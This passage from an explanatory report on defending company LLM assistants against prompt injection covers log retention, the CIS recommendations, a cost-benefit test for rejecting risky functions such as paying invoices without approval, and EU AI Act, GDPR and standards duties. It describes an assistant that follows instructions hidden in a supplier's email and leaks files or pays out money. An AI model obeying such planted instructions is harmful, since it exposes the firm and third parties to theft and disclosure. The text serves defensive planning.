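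The firm can keep different parts of the log for different periods. For example, it might delete full prompts after 90 days but keep a short record of each action's time, tool, recipient and document numbers for a year. The right period depends on how long leaks go unnoticed. Suppose the firm discovers half of them within 30 days and 90 per cent within 90 days. Extending retention from 30 to 90 days then triples the amount of text it holds but lets it investigate up to 40 per cent more of all leaks. Extending it to a year roughly quadruples the amount again and helps with at most the remaining 10 per cent. When an alert or complaint arrives, staff can exempt the relevant entries from deletion.

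It can also store references instead of copies. The contract is already in the file system, so the log needs only its number, version and hash. The supplier's email needs more care because someone may delete it and it is the text most likely to contain the attack. A hash doesn't always hide personal data, though. Anyone who knows that a hash represents a salary could compute the hashes of all plausible salaries and find the match.

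Masking names and account numbers reduces the harm if the log leaks, but it can destroy evidence. If the software masks every email address, an investigator can't see where a contract was sent. The firm could keep the original values in an encrypted store that two people have to open together. It should also forbid managers from using the log to judge employees' performance. Employees who expect to be judged this way may turn to an outside chatbot on their phones, where the firm has no log.

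### What the Center for Internet Security recommends

In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that publishes widely used security controls, addresses state, local, tribal and territorial governments. CIS (2026) recommends six actions:

- Set clear rules for how and when employees may use generative AI.
- Limit the AI's access to sensitive systems and data through least privilege.
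- Require human approval before AI tools run code or make high-impact changes, such as erasing data.
- Keep inventories of the data, systems and tools that AI platforms can reach.
- Train staff to recognise new risks, including prompt injection.
- Include AI in penetration tests, in which testers attack the organisation's systems with its permission.

Help Net Security also lists regular log reviews, from the same report. Limits and oversight come before filters in the list, which fits the test results on adaptive attacks. Training is probably the weakest of the six measures against indirect injection, because employees can't recognise an instruction they never see. It should work better against careless pasting. CIS invites enquiries about its penetration testing services, so it has an interest in the last recommendation.

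None of the six tells an organisation when it should decide not to use an assistant at all.

### When should a firm reject a use?

David C argues that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. He wants the people who own that risk to understand that no product will remove it, and he warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. To judge the stakes, he suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the LLM's tools. For the company assistant, that means a stranger searching the purchasing files and sending mail in the firm's name.

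David C's standard applies only to systems that can't tolerate the residual risk, and most summaries of supplier mail can. Firms could object that the standard would make them give up useful systems. They already tolerate residual risk elsewhere, since employees fall for fraudulent invoices, and if an assistant replaces a process that also fails, the fair comparison is between the two failure rates. This is a good objection to a general ban, but David C doesn't propose one.

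A proportionate decision would start by comparing the value of each function with the loss it could cause. If the assistant saves 50 employees half an hour a day, it saves 5,500 hours over 220 days, worth £165,000 at £30 an hour. If a serious leak would cost £500,000, the assistant is worth having as long as the chance of a leak stays below 33 per cent a year (165,000 ÷ 500,000). Nobody knows the true probability, but a firm with good permissions and an approval step can be fairly confident that it is lower.

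The firm might also consider letting the assistant pay invoices without approval. This would save another 300 hours, or £9,000, but a misled assistant could pay out £2 million. The function is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 0.45 per cent a year. No test the firm could afford would show that the chance is that low against attackers who adapt, so the firm should reject the payment function and keep the rest.

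The sum leaves out some things that matter. A loss of £2 million might bankrupt a small firm, which makes it worse than the average suggests. Some harm can't be undone: a firm can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't make a disclosed medical record secret again. The harm may also fall on people who gain nothing from the system, such as a job applicant whose records leak from a tool that saves the personnel department time. The firm shouldn't be free to accept that risk on the applicant's behalf, and legal duties limit its freedom to do so.

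### Binding law

#### Article 15 and its new dates

The cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems, such as those that decide about jobs, education or access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must address poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality.

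Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a prompt injection emailed by a stranger fits its wording well. It is less clear whether the article covers direct injection by an employee, who is authorised to use the system but not to see certain files, such as those on a pending merger.

An assistant that answers suppliers is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the personnel department used it to rank job applicants. A firm that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. Batzolis and colleagues blur the division between these duties by assigning logging and human oversight to the deployer under Articles 12 and 14. Those articles set out what the provider must build into the system, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep the logs under its control for at least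 six months.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation entered into force on 27 July and delays most of the high-risk obligations. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus also clarifies who benefits from a grace period for systems already on the market. Under this rule, a system that a provider introduces before the relevant date can generally avoid the new duties until its design changes significantly.

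No company therefore has to comply with Article 15 yet at the end of 2026. Once it applies, the word "appropriate" will still leave a lot to interpretation. Nolte et al. (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and want their analysis to inform the technical standards and measurement methods that should specify what it requires. If a provider claimed that its system resists 99 per cent of attacks, nobody could tell without an agreed test whether those attacks were static or adaptive.

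#### General-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, using adversarial tests among other methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties are not among the high-risk obligations that the Omnibus postponed.

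Article 55 gives the firm only indirect protection because it concerns large-scale risks and the security of the model itself. A developer could comply fully and still provide a model that sometimes follows instructions in a supplier's email. Batzolis and colleagues also note that these provisions call for documentation and testing but not for outside verification of the developer's design choices.

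#### Data protection

The GDPR matters more to the company assistant today because it already applies whenever the assistant handles personal data. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including regular testing, and takes into account their cost and the state of the art. It binds both the firm that decides why to process the data and the provider that processes it on the firm's behalf. The firm generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The UK has its own version of the GDPR with similar duties.

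Data-protection law doesn't cover everything a misled assistant could leak. A list of steel prices contains no personal data, so leaking it might breach a contract with the supplier but not the GDPR.

### Voluntary standards

The European standards body ETSI sets out baseline security requirements for AI in TS 104 223. David C uses them to organise his advice on awareness, design, making attacks harder and monitoring. ETSI also has a European Standard on the subject, EN 304 223. Batzolis and colleagues count 13 principles in it, across five phases that run up to a system's retirement, but consider its guidance high-level. A European Standard is not in itself law, and following one gives a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the European Commission has listed it for that purpose.

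ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It includes risk assessment, oversight of suppliers and internal audits. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. Certification shows that the firm has a process for managing its assistants, but not that any particular assistant would resist a hostile email.

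NIST plans more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt the security controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue to one technology. US federal agencies already have to use those controls. The planned overlays cover five cases, including assistants built on an LLM, single agents and groups of agents. For a single agent, an overlay could turn a general control on least privilege into a rule about which tools the agent may call. NIST says the overlays are voluntary and organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

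NIST's control overlays are also late, and firms have no finished overlay to follow for LLM assistants. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft near the end of 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than generating text. It planned to release first drafts in the series by the end of June and finish in 2027. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the January outline as the newest document. The main change since January was the project's name, which went from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

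| Rule or standard | Whom it binds | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies now |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data, and their processors | Applies now |
| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to them | Published |
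| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Published; certification available |
| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Nobody | In development |

### Does compliance reduce successful attacks?

There is no good evidence yet that complying with these laws and standards makes AI systems more secure. Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet, so it can't have produced results, and NIST hasn't finished its overlays for assistants. The experiments on permissions and output filters support some of the measures that standards recommend, but they tested the measures directly rather than the effect of compliance, and a certified firm can still implement those measures badly.

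Counting incidents wouldn't reliably show whether certification makes assistants more secure. Firms that comply keep better logs and have to report more, so their recorded incidents could rise even as successful attacks fell. Firms that volunteer for certification may also have been more careful to begin with. A better study would have the same red team attack similar assistants at certified and uncertified firms, without knowing which firms were certified, and repeat the attacks after some of the uncertified firms had become certified.
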